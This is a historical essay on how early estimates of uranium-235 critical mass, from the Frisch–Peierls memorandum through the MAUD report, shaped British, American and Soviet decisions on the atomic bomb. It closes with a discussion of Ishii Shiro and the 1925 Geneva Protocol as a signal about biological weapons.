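Peierls first approached the subject as a mathematical problem. The French physicist Francis Perrin had published a rough calculation of the size at which a block of uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and Peierls thought he could improve on it. He hesitated to publish his version because the topic seemed dangerous, but Frisch reassured him. A recent paper by Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler implied that fast neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, so the formula appeared to have no practical use. Peierls published it in a Cambridge journal in the autumn of 1939, without putting any numbers into the formula.

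Peierls had considered the hazard and made a reasonable judgement based on what he knew. A few months later, he and Frisch used the same formula in the memorandum because they had thought of applying it to a different material.

Frisch and Peierls were free to work on nuclear physics partly because officials expected little from it. Mark Chadwick (2021) explains in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* that both men were classed as enemy aliens, and that the authorities let them work in the field because it seemed less sensitive than radar.

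According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235. Peierls remembered the question as a kind of science fiction, but he already had the formula for critical mass. They guessed the missing numbers and were amazed at how small the answer was, since they would intuitively have expected tons.

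### Critical mass and the estimate of 600 grams

Critical mass is the smallest amount of a nuclear material that can sustain a chain reaction. There is a minimum because neutrons escape through the surface. Doubling a sphere's radius makes its surface four times as large but its volume eight times as large, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape. A larger sphere therefore has a higher f, the fraction of neutrons that cause another fission, in the earlier formula k = ν × f. At the critical mass, k reaches 1. The critical mass depends on the material's purity, density and shape, and on what surrounds it. The figures below are for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235.

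To calculate the critical mass from Peierls's formula, he and Frisch needed the density of the metal, the average number of neutrons per fission, and the relevant cross-sections. A cross-section is the effective size of a nucleus as a target for a passing neutron, measured in barns. If the cross-section for fission is large, a neutron travels only a short distance before it splits a nucleus, and a small sphere is enough. Nobody had a sample of pure uranium-235 to measure, so they assumed 2.3 neutrons per fission and a fission cross-section of 10 barns, and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

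The modern value for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, some 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Their figure for the number of neutrons released per fission was close to the true one of about 2.5, but they overestimated the fission cross-section for fast neutrons, which is only about 1.2 barns. Their sphere was only about four times too narrow, but the error in its mass was much larger because the mass of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius.

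Peierls later said that he and Frisch had taken Bohr and Wheeler's theory too literally. Mark Chadwick suspects that a measurement made in Paris also misled them. It gave a cross-section of 10 to 11 barns, but this was for natural uranium and included every way a neutron could interact with a nucleus, even bouncing off. Bohr and Wheeler's own paper contained a better measurement by Merle Tuve's group in Washington, from which a reader could infer a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but seem to have missed the measurement.

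### The argument of the memorandum

The two men then roughly estimated the size of the explosion and convinced themselves that a fair share of the energy would be released before the material flew apart. Peierls recalled that they concluded the weapon would be worth having even if the separation plant cost as much as a battleship. He admitted in 1979 that the real cost would have paid for many battleships.

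Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote up their results in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, which consisted of a seven-page technical paper and a three-page summary for non-physicists. In the summary, they estimated that the bomb would have the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city, and warned that windborne radioactive material might kill people several miles away. They conceded that the methods for separating isotopes were slow and that nobody had used them on uranium, but they thought the cost "certainly not prohibitive". The only real uncertainty they admitted was the critical size, which rested on unconfirmed theory. They wrote that the bomb would be harder to make if the critical size was much larger than a pound.

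Frisch and Peierls had no evidence of a German project. But all the theoretical data had been published, so it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was already developing the weapon. A separation plant might also be too small to attract attention. They suggested watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a chemist in Munich who had invented what they considered the best separation method.

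It was also possible that nobody in Germany had thought of it. In that case, Frisch and Peierls wrote, the government had to keep their report secret, because "any rumour about the connection between uranium separation and a super-bomb" might start a German scientist thinking along the right lines. This is a clear description of an idea hazard, seventy years before Bostrom defined the term. The connection was less secret than they feared, since Bohr had described it to a public meeting and American newspapers had printed it. But nobody had printed how much separated uranium a bomb would need, so a German physicist who had read about Bohr's remark could still assume, as Bohr did, that the job was hopelessly large.

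If Germany got the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Britain would need to have one ready, but separating the uranium would take several months at best, so it would be too late to start when Britain learned that Germany had finished. Frisch and Peierls therefore urged the government to begin making the bomb quickly, even if it never meant to attack anyone with it. In *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Brown calls this the first statement of mutual deterrence.

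Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could properly use the bomb in any other way, because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. This, they wrote, "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They considered exploding it under water near a naval base, but expected flooding and radiation to kill many civilians even there.

The memorandum's warning about Germany, its estimate of feasibility and its proposal to build a bomb all depend on its figure for the critical mass, so a reader who accepted that figure had very little left to object to. If a pound of uranium-235 is enough, Britain has a good chance of success at a bearable cost, which raises p and lowers C in the decision rule set out earlier. A German team has the same advantages, which raises q, the chance that a rival builds first. Because so little uranium-235 is needed, failing to find a German plant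 is no reassurance. And because no shelter would protect against the bomb, L, the loss from being beaten, is enormous.

A counter-threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so Britain would eventually have had to reveal the secret that Frisch and Peierls wanted it to keep. They did not discuss when it should do so. They also did not consider that if German intelligence discovered a British project, Germany would have the same reason to build a bomb that they were giving Britain. These may have seemed minor worries to a country already at war with Hitler.

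### The MAUD Committee

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, who sent it to Henry Tizard. Tizard asked George Thomson to assemble a group of physicists to examine it. Tizard and Thomson had both dealt with the warnings of 1939, which had not convinced Tizard. Peierls recalled that the committee that received the memorandum had just decided that nothing useful could be done with uranium in wartime and was about to disband.

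The new group first met in April 1940 and soon took the name MAUD, after its members misread a telegram from Bohr that mentioned Maud Ray, his housekeeper. The members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and now ran the physics laboratory at Liverpool. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

The memorandum had called for production to start, but the committee instead spent the next fifteen months finding out whether Frisch and Peierls were right. It commissioned research at Liverpool, Birmingham, Cambridge and Oxford universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's largest chemical company.

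James Chadwick saw that the memorandum's critical mass was almost certainly too low, because Tuve's measurement implied a fission cross-section about 25 times smaller than the one it used. But he suspected that Tuve's figure was too small. It was far below the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns, which he remembered Bohr regarding as the upper limit for the fission cross-section. The true value was therefore likely to lie between Tuve's figure and the memorandum's, as it does. To find out, he and Frisch began measurements at Liverpool with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. It had been ready only just before the war, and in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of James Chadwick by Charles Weiner* (1969), he recalled that this was its first real use.

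By the end of 1940, according to the Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*, nothing had contradicted the prediction that a bomb was possible, and separating uranium-235 on an industrial scale looked feasible. In a report that December, two of the committee's researchers at Cambridge, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather, identified element 94, later called plutonium, as a second possible material and argued that it would probably need an even smaller critical mass than uranium-235.

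James Chadwick asked Geoffrey Taylor, a Cambridge physicist and a leading authority on explosions, how much damage the bomb would do. Taylor replied with a handwritten note on 10 May 1941, and Brown summarises his calculation in *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. A bomb with 10 kilograms of uranium would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, but its blast would resemble that of only 300 to 500 tons, because much of the energy would heat the air. However, the shock wave would last longer than that of an ordinary explosion and so do more harm to buildings. Chadwick had by then concluded that a nuclear bomb was "inevitable".

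### The report of July 1941

James Chadwick drafted much of the MAUD Committee's report on a uranium bomb, which the committee completed in July 1941. The members wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had become more and more convinced as they went on. This was useful for an official to know because, by the earlier reasoning about likelihood ratios, a favourable report from doubters is stronger evidence than one from enthusiasts, provided that the doubters would have reported failure. Many of the members had been ready to give up a year before.

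They revised the critical mass upwards. Mark Chadwick compares the values behind the successive estimates:

| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD report, "most likely" | 2 | 3 | 9 kg |
| MAUD report, "pessimistic" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 kg |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 kg |

The pessimistic figure was nearly right, but the committee based its plans on a figure near the lower one. It described a bomb containing about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235, with the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant to make a kilogram a day, enough for three such bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. ICI, after consulting an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers, estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

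The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money. It still considered the scheme "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war", and recommended continuing the work with the highest priority.

The MAUD Committee's report (1941) gives Germany much less space than the memorandum did. The committee noted that the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which it now considered of little immediate use for a weapon, and warned that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". As Brown says, the plan for a deterrent had disappeared, and the bomb had become simply a new weapon. The recommendations also left out Frisch and Peierls's doubt about whether Britain should use it. Some of their reasoning survived as the fear effect without any particular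 rival. The committee argued that even if the war ended first, the effort would not be wasted, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" of such power.

By September 1941 Churchill, his scientific advisers and the chiefs of staff had accepted the recommendation. Brown describes Britain as the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, but it could not carry out the decision alone. A year later it lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot separation plant, and the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, told Churchill that building a full one was impossible in wartime. The estimate of £5 million (about $20 million at the time) was roughly a hundredth of what the whole American project eventually cost. The American project was much broader, but the British had still plainly underestimated the industrial effort.

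### How much the mistake mattered

The low figure probably mattered most at the beginning. Frisch and Peierls expected the separation to take several months. A plant that took three months to produce 600 grams would take about 19 years to produce 46 kilograms, and a warning that Germany might have a bomb by 1959 would not have seemed urgent in March 1940. They could have proposed a plant 77 times as large, but they would have found it harder to call the cost "certainly not prohibitive" or to argue that Germany could hide one. With the right cross-section they might still have written to the government, since 46 kilograms is far less than the tons they had expected, but they would have had a weaker case for starting production at once.

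The error mattered less once the committee began work, because James Chadwick had noticed it and the research was partly designed to correct it. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the estimate "far too low" but the analysis behind it "fundamentally sound", and the committee's results support that. The memorandum's important finding, that the critical mass was a matter of kilograms, was correct. At a kilogram a day, the plant in the MAUD report would have produced the true critical mass in about six and a half weeks, which is much slower than three bombs a month but still enough for a weapons programme. The error did partly affect the British decision, though, because even the "most likely" value was five times too low.

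A mistake in the other direction might have led Frisch and Peierls to set the paper aside. If they had noticed Tuve's measurement and accepted it, they would have calculated a critical mass far above 46 kilograms. The Paris note of April 1939 had also made a chain reaction look easier than it was, by overstating the number of neutrons. It may not be a coincidence that both papers erred in this direction. Scientists have a reason to alert their government if they wrongly find that a weapon is easy to make, but not if they wrongly find that it is impossible, so the warnings that reach officials will tend to overstate how feasible a weapon is.

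### Earlier warnings without a number

The memorandum led Britain to set up a committee of leading physicists within weeks and to decide to build a bomb within eighteen months. The warnings of 1939 had led only to inquiries about Belgian uranium and a few experiments. The United States government had a letter signed by Einstein but no comparable estimate, and its Uranium Committee was still spending very little at the end of 1940.

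Brown contrasts the letter's "vague warning" with the memorandum's detailed technical argument, but he also attributes the urgency of the British work to the immediate Nazi threat, which the Americans did not face. Germany conquered France within weeks of the committee's first meeting. Oliphant was also a persistent advocate who persuaded officials that "the whole thing must be taken rather seriously".

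The war alone is not a good explanation, however, because Britain had already been at war for six months when Frisch and Peierls wrote. Until then, the war had been a reason to drop uranium research in favour of work with quicker results. Their estimate changed that by suggesting that a bomb could be small enough to carry by air and built soon enough to affect the war. It also gave sceptics a figure to check. James Chadwick could decide that the cross-section of 10 barns was wrong and measure a better one, whereas an official who heard in 1939 that uranium might yield a terrible explosive could only believe it or not.

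Frederick Lindemann's change of mind is perhaps the clearest sign of the effect. In 1939 he had been as doubtful as Tizard that a bomb was feasible. Shortly before the MAUD report appeared, Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, warned Churchill that whoever had a separation plant "should be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world". Now that he believed the bomb was feasible, he worried about being at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour, by which he meant the United States, if it got the bomb first.

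### Why German scientists did not make the same case

German physicists could read Peierls's formula and the Bohr–Wheeler paper, and they were as capable as anyone of combining them. Peierls thought they might never have asked the question in the right form. Obtaining a large quantity of pure uranium-235 seemed so impractical that physicists had no obvious reason to calculate what it would do, and without that calculation they had no reason to ask what separating it would cost. The same circular reasoning had held back everyone else until Frisch happened to put the question to Peierls, who had just published the formula.

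Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, gives a more personal explanation. He writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years and was beyond Germany's means in wartime. In his account, Heisenberg "refrained" from calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved that the difficulties spared him a moral decision. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for many years after the war and is openly sympathetic to him. The missing calculation is equally consistent with a deliberate choice and with Peierls's view that someone who thinks a project is hopeless doesn't work out its details.

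The Germans did have some figures, though they varied widely. Gottstein reports statements by Heisenberg that range from about ten kilograms to tons. Peierls had heard that Heisenberg, when asked at a meeting how large an atomic bomb would be, said about the size of a football, which is roughly right for the uranium-235 alone. In early 1942, Army Ordnance estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive. That range includes the true value and is no worse than the one in the MAUD report.

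A roughly correct number was not enough to persuade a government to act. The British estimate came with a calculation that other physicists had checked, a plant design, and a price and date from an industrial company. The German army had only an estimate with a wide range, and by then it wanted weapons it could use soon. Heisenberg's own expectations were already low. In a private letter of October 1941, a few weeks after Churchill accepted the MAUD recommendation, he dismissed the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction as *Phantasterei*, imagination run wild, though he did not rule it out for the distant future.

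## How the MAUD report reached Washington and Moscow

The MAUD Committee wrote its report for British ministers, but the Americans received a draft in July 1941, and a Soviet agent in London passed the report to Moscow in October. Both governments could learn from it that a bomb might be made within two or three years, using about ten kilograms of uranium-235. President Roosevelt approved a larger American effort that October, but Soviet officials did almost nothing with the report for nearly a year.

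### The Academy reports and the British draft

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American war research, spent the first half of 1941 trying to find out whether uranium research deserved substantial funding. He asked the National Academy of Sciences, whose panel under the physicist Arthur Compton answered in May that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. The panel had discussed only bombs that relied on slow neutrons, which would be poor explosives. Bush added engineers to the panel and asked for a second opinion. In a new report dated 11 July, the panel supported further research but promised no early military use. In an appendix, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley suggested that plutonium might make a very powerful bomb, though chemists had so far made only traces of it.

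Bush's disappointment ended several days later when, according to *Turning the Corner*, he and James Conant, the president of Harvard and his closest colleague in this work, received the MAUD draft from their London liaison office. They learned from it that fast neutrons would work in purified uranium-235, that an existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Their own advisers had told them none of this. The British had also chosen gaseous diffusion over plutonium and three other methods of separating isotopes. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through fine barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly faster.

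The predicted date probably mattered to Bush as much as the physics. He wanted results that would count if the United States soon entered the war, so the British forecast of a bomb in 1943 suited him far better than the Academy panel's forecast of 1945 or later. The panel proved right about the date, and the British were about two years too optimistic.

American scientists had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, so they already knew the general idea. *Turning the Corner* attributes the draft's effect to its specific plans and to the standing of the scientists behind it, whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all trusted. The draft was also a reminder that Germans had discovered fission and that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now reserved for uranium research. The Uranium Committee had heard about the institute in April 1940 and done very little,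 but the same news was more alarming to people who now thought someone could build a bomb in two years.

Mark Oliphant, who had passed the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to Tizard, flew to the United States in late August, officially on radar business. He later said he had found that Lyman Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe without showing them to the Uranium Committee. Oliphant told its members plainly that the subject was a bomb, then went to see Lawrence, who took up the cause with Compton and Conant. Bush and Conant, who would decide, already had the draft despite Briggs, so Oliphant's visit mattered more for its effect on other physicists, whose support Bush needed.

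Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. Bush had put Enrico Fermi in charge of theoretical studies and Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, in charge of isotope separation. He had also asked Compton for a third Academy report, this time with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results. Compton's panel reported on 6 November that a bomb was feasible and would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, according to Smyth's official account. The panel expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort.

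The American estimate was more cautious than the British one on every important point, but it was still enough to justify going ahead. Compton's panel reached a different conclusion in November than in July mainly because Bush, having read the MAUD draft, knew to ask it a better question. The panel had discovered little about uranium in between.

### What Soviet agents sent in 1941

Soviet physicists had got further by themselves than London or Washington knew. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a published paper by Peierls prompted their work. This was the paper on critical mass that Peierls had hesitated to print and Frisch had thought harmless. The German invasion in June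 ended Zeldovich and Khariton's work before they could publish the result.

The Soviet government had shown little interest. In July 1940 three senior academicians wrote to Nikolai Bulganin, the deputy head of the government, that Britain, the United States and Germany were working "feverishly" on uranium and had assigned "huge outlays" to it. This was badly wrong, since the American committee had spent almost nothing. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a history based on Russian publications, prints the letter and describes several weapon proposals that officials ignored. One of the proposers, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued from published research that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235. Khariton later judged that the bomb Maslov and his colleagues had designed had nothing to do with a real one. Most Soviet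 scientists thought any practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away.

Intelligence from London contradicted them. According to Shamberg, a message in September 1941 reported that a British committee had met on the 16th and concluded that a bomb could be ready in two years. It also reported that the chiefs of staff had decided to start building a plant. The MAUD report followed in October. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that such secret reports overturned the Soviet assumption that a fission weapon was far off, though this took many months.

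Historians disagree about who supplied the papers. Shamberg credits the September message to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat. Holloway names John Cairncross as the source of the MAUD report. Maclean and Cairncross both belonged to the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet agents. Cairncross was the private secretary of Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the September meeting. In a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, two American writers cited a KGB footnote that named Maclean, and Cairncross wrote that the charge against him had "no foundation in fact". He said it rested on his name appearing on the cover of a committee's minutes.

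Later evidence points to Cairncross. *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?* (Burrell, 1998) quotes a memorandum by the wartime head of Soviet foreign intelligence that names him as the first source of atomic material, at the end of 1941. The historian Donald Cameron Watt objected that the memorandum showed what the KGB wanted people to believe, because its successor had chosen which files to release. But *Translation of original notes from KGB archival files* (Vassiliev, 2007), a Russian journalist's notes from the service's archives, includes a routine request from November 1941. Moscow had heard a rumour about a new explosive, guessed that the explosive was uranium-235, and asked London to check through "Liszt", Cairncross's code name. The officers who sent the request presumably already thought he could find out about uranium.

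### Why Beria suspected a trick

Holloway gives two reasons why the Soviet government took no action on the MAUD report. German armies were advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was not a priority. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the police and foreign intelligence, also suspected that the Cambridge agents were part of a trap, because their information was too good.

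Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Beria suspected a ploy to lead the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Shamberg attributes the same suspicion to Stalin, who did not believe that such a destructive bomb was possible. The suspicion was reasonable for people who could not judge the physics. Britain and the Soviet Union had been allies for only a few months, and a forged report would have been a good way to waste a rival's scarce engineers. Even after the Soviet project began, Beria told its scientists that if the material proved to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars".

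A feasibility signal changes a reader's estimate only as far as the reader believes it. The actor in the earlier example gave a technology a 0.02 chance of working and would build only above 0.05. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 12.25 raised the estimate to 0.20, so the actor built. Suppose instead that the actor receives the same warning but suspects a trick, and thinks it only twice as likely to arrive if the technology is feasible as if it is not. The odds then rise from 1:49 to 2:49, a probability of about 0.04, and the actor does not build.

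Washington could evaluate the report more easily because it came openly from an ally and Bush could give it to physicists who were able to check it. In Moscow it stayed with intelligence officials, who could assess the agent who supplied it but not the physics. Igor Kurchatov, the Leningrad physicist who would lead the Soviet project, did not see it until October or November 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, and that very good physicists had clearly written the report. The quality of the physics had made Beria suspicious, but it gave Kurchatov a reason to believe the report, because detailed physics that will satisfy an expert is much harder to forge than a minister's letterhead.

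### Secret spending as evidence

By early 1942 the reports described what Britain was doing as well as what its scientists thought. On 10 March Beria signed a letter to Stalin which said that Britain's best scientists, research establishments and large companies were working together on uranium-235, and that the projects were especially secret. The academicians had made a similar claim in 1940, but the new letter was based on stolen documents.

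Evidence of a secret weapons program can persuade a rival more than a public statement does. A government can easily announce a weapon it doesn't have, and often has a motive to exaggerate. It can't impress anyone with spending it keeps secret, so it is most likely spending the money because its own experts expect results. Faking a program convincingly would take real physicists and factories, which Britain could hardly spare in 1941. This reasoning fails if the secret is planted, as Beria feared. It is safer when several unconnected sources report the same activity.

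One such source was in New York. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University, told a friend who was a Soviet contact that he was working on a "radio-active bomb" that might devastate an area hundreds of miles across. The friend scoffed, and Hiskey, annoyed, said more than he had intended and then swore him to silence. In its reply of 5 April, recorded in Vassiliev's notes, Moscow accepted the news as accurate but said it exaggerated the progress made. Moscow then asked for details of isotope separation, detonators and protection against radiation.

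Hiskey had also said that the Germans were far ahead and might already be able to use such a bomb. But the German army had decided that winter to give up its uranium project. Moscow thus received American fear of Germany as if it were information about Germany, and asked its New York station what advantage the Germans had. An agent in Switzerland also reported active German research under Hahn and Heisenberg. These reports raised q, the believed chance that a rival would build the bomb first, partly because they described a German effort that hardly existed.

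### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov reached a similar conclusion without access to secret reports. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron to set them off. He was called up after the invasion but kept thinking about fission. He looked through foreign physics journals and noticed that American, British and German scientists no longer published on the subject. He inferred that their governments had made the research secret because they were developing weapons.

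At the end of 1941 Flyorov got permission to argue for a bomb before leading academicians in Kazan, who listened with interest but made no decision. He also wrote to physicists and officials, mostly without result. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin that nuclear weapons would revolutionise warfare, and that it would be a disaster if other countries had them first.

Flyorov's inference from the silence in physics journals was clever but less secure than it looks in hindsight. Physicists publish less in wartime anyway, as they move to radar and other urgent work. The silence counted as evidence only because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics and so many of its best-known researchers stopped publishing at the same time. It also revealed little about the size of the secret work. American journals stopped printing fission papers in mid-1940 because physicists thought the results dangerous,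 when the government was spending only a few thousand dollars on uranium. Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States by the time he wrote to Stalin, but mostly wrong about Germany, where the secret work was a small reactor programme.

Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical espionage for the Soviet foreign intelligence service, noticed the same gap. Shamberg writes that Kvasnikov asked the service's stations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where uranium research was going on. His request may have mattered more than Flyorov's letters, since spies then knew what to look for.

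Withholding papers therefore protected technical details that could have helped others build a bomb, but it also signaled that a bomb was feasible. The Germans did not get Fermi's measurement of graphite, but an attentive reader could see that fission papers were missing. Journals could have hidden the gap by continuing to print harmless fission papers, which would have served the same purpose as the meaningless messages in Wiener's comparison. But physicists would have had to agree on which papers were harmless, and in 1940 they had already struggled to agree to stop publishing.

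### The Soviet decision of 1942

Abram Ioffe, Kurchatov's former director in Leningrad, drafted the order that restarted the work, and Stalin signed it on 28 September 1942. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), whose published title mislabels the Soviet committee as Ukrainian, ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory, separate enough uranium-235 for experiments, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Like Roosevelt a year earlier, Stalin was funding a feasibility study and had not yet decided to build a bomb.

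Popular Russian accounts favour Flyorov's letter as the explanation. Shamberg thinks the letter was not decisive and merely added to the many intelligence reports. This view is more convincing, since Flyorov's earlier letters had made the same argument and failed. However, Flyorov's prediction agreed with the spies' reports, and he plainly had not got it from them. Holloway adds that news of German work on a bomb had reached Stalin by another route.

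Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, argues that Stalin turned to the bomb seriously once the fighting at Stalingrad eased. That cannot explain the order he signed on 28 September 1942, when German troops were inside the city and the Soviet counter-offensive was more than seven weeks away, but it is a better explanation for the decisions that followed. On 27 November, with the German army at Stalingrad surrounded, the State Defence Committee ordered uranium mining to begin. The next day Moscow told its London station that the leadership intended to make a "decision of national importance" about uranium and needed more material. The committee formally established the project on 11 February 1943, nine days after the last German troops in the city surrendered.

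To issue the September order, officials probably needed only enough confidence in the evidence to justify a few laboratories. By the time of the February decision, Kurchatov, a competent physicist, had read the MAUD report and vouched for it, and the country was better able to act on it.

### What the later spying added

The MAUD report told Soviet readers that a bomb was possible and gave some enabling detail, such as the recommended method of separating uranium. Spies supplied much more detail from 1943. Engelbert Broda, an Austrian physical chemist at Cambridge, worked for Hans von Halban, who had co-written the Paris papers of 1939. In January 1943 Broda met a Soviet officer at an underground station in London and agreed to write regular reports. He could read the bulletins that the Americans sent to his laboratory, so he reported on American work as well as British. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born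 physicist, later passed on information from Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb.

This information could help a Soviet team succeed, but it had much less effect on how badly the government wanted a bomb. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In *Letter from Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, he complained to Beria that the situation "remains completely unsatisfactory" despite improvements. As late as May 1945 Kurchatov was asking for only about 400 more people for the laboratory.

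Intelligence had been enough for Stalin to start a small programme, but he ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima removed his remaining doubt. He had known about the American project and its first test in July 1945, but Shamberg thinks the use of the bomb made a far deeper impression on him. Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, also finds that he was wary of what the intelligence services told him about the American bomb. Within two weeks of the attack, he had set up a special committee under Beria with almost unlimited powers. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining and construction.

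It is hard to say how much time the spies saved, because stolen designs could not supply uranium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though he thinks they would have moved more slowly. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough ore, and the large deposits in eastern Germany were discovered only in 1946. Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found hidden in a German town had saved them a year in building their first reactor.

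## Biological weapons: the 1925 ban and al-Qaeda's 1999 message

Vannevar Bush and Igor Kurchatov took the atomic bomb seriously after reading detailed physics. In two well-known stories, people took biological weapons seriously after noticing only that others feared them. The Japanese army doctor Ishii Shiro is said to have decided that germ weapons must be effective because states had agreed in 1925 to ban them, though his reasoning is known only from later writers. Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in 1999, in a message that survives, that his enemies' worries had drawn his attention to such weapons.

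### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

On 17 June 1925, a Geneva conference on the arms trade adopted a one-page protocol banning the wartime use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders, in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the ban covered only use. States could still develop, make and store the weapons. They kept the right to retaliate in kind and were not bound by the ban in dealing with states that had not joined. Japan refused to ratify the Protocol until after the Second World War, according to the editorial *Chemical and biological weapons*.

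Ishii, then a young army doctor, later founded Unit 731, the centre of Japan's biological weapons programme, whose staff experimented on prisoners in occupied China and killed them. Tsuneishi (2005) writes in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* that "it is said" the signing of the Protocol first convinced Ishii of the need for biological weapons. Tsuneishi, a leading Japanese specialist who elsewhere relies on army records, gives no source for this. Later retellings add the reasoning that a weapon worth prohibiting must be very powerful.

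Other accounts of how Ishii came to support biological warfare leave out the treaty. The American historian Sheldon Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, writes that by 1926 Ishii believed biological warfare was the weapon of the future, but does not mention the Protocol as a reason. *Factories of Death*, a review in the London Review of Books of Harris's book on the programme, says that Ishii began lobbying for biological warfare after reading a report about it in 1925. The reviewer does not identify the report, but if it came out of the Geneva negotiations, the accounts largely agree.

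Documents are unlikely to settle the matter. Johnson (2021) notes in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation* that the Japanese army burned almost all the records of the experiments as the war ended. The oldest official document on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knew of is a memorandum on the army's organisation in Manchuria, dated 23 April 1936, almost eleven years after the Protocol. American investigators in occupied Japan also dated the army's offensive work from 1936, according to a note accompanying George Merck's *Report to the Secretary of War* of January 1946, which Merck had prepared before their findings arrived.

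The people involved were also unreliable witnesses after the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, 'Factories of Death' in WWII* describes how Ishii's funeral was staged, with priests and mourners, to mislead American investigators. In 1947 some of the Japanese scientists told Norbert Fell, an American sent to interview them, that they had taken up biological warfare only after catching Soviet spies who were carrying germs. If true, this would be a clear case of the fear effect, but the scientists were asking for American protection at the time, and a story about Soviet aggression suited them. Any explanation Ishii gave in those years would need the same caution.

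The claim about the Protocol is plausible because it fits the date when Ishii became interested and comes from a careful historian, but the historian reports it as hearsay.

### What a ban reveals about a weapon

If Ishii did reason this way, he took the treaty as a sign that biological weapons were feasible, and it was a poor sign. A ban is evidence that a weapon works only if states are more likely to ban weapons that work than weapons that don't. In the 1920s, states may have been more likely to ban the ones that didn't. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, as Zanders recounts, the main naval powers agreed to prohibit chemical warfare. Generals knew by then that aeroplanes were useful, but a subcommittee at the same conference concluded that nobody could prohibit their use in war or effectively limit their number.

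Military men had not asked for the ban on gas either. In 1920 the officers who advised the League of Nations judged gas no crueller than certain other weapons if used only against combatants. Governments kept returning to the subject largely because the press and the public cared about it.

The 1925 treaty extended its ban on gas to germ weapons. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a history of the negotiations, examines why Poland insisted on including them. A government can ask for such a clause because it fears a future invention, even if it has no evidence that the weapon exists. A reader of the Protocol could fairly infer that diplomats considered germ warfare horrible and conceivable. That inference might raise V, the value of having the weapon in the decision rule set out earlier, but the Protocol gave almost no information about p, the chance that an army could make the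 weapon work.

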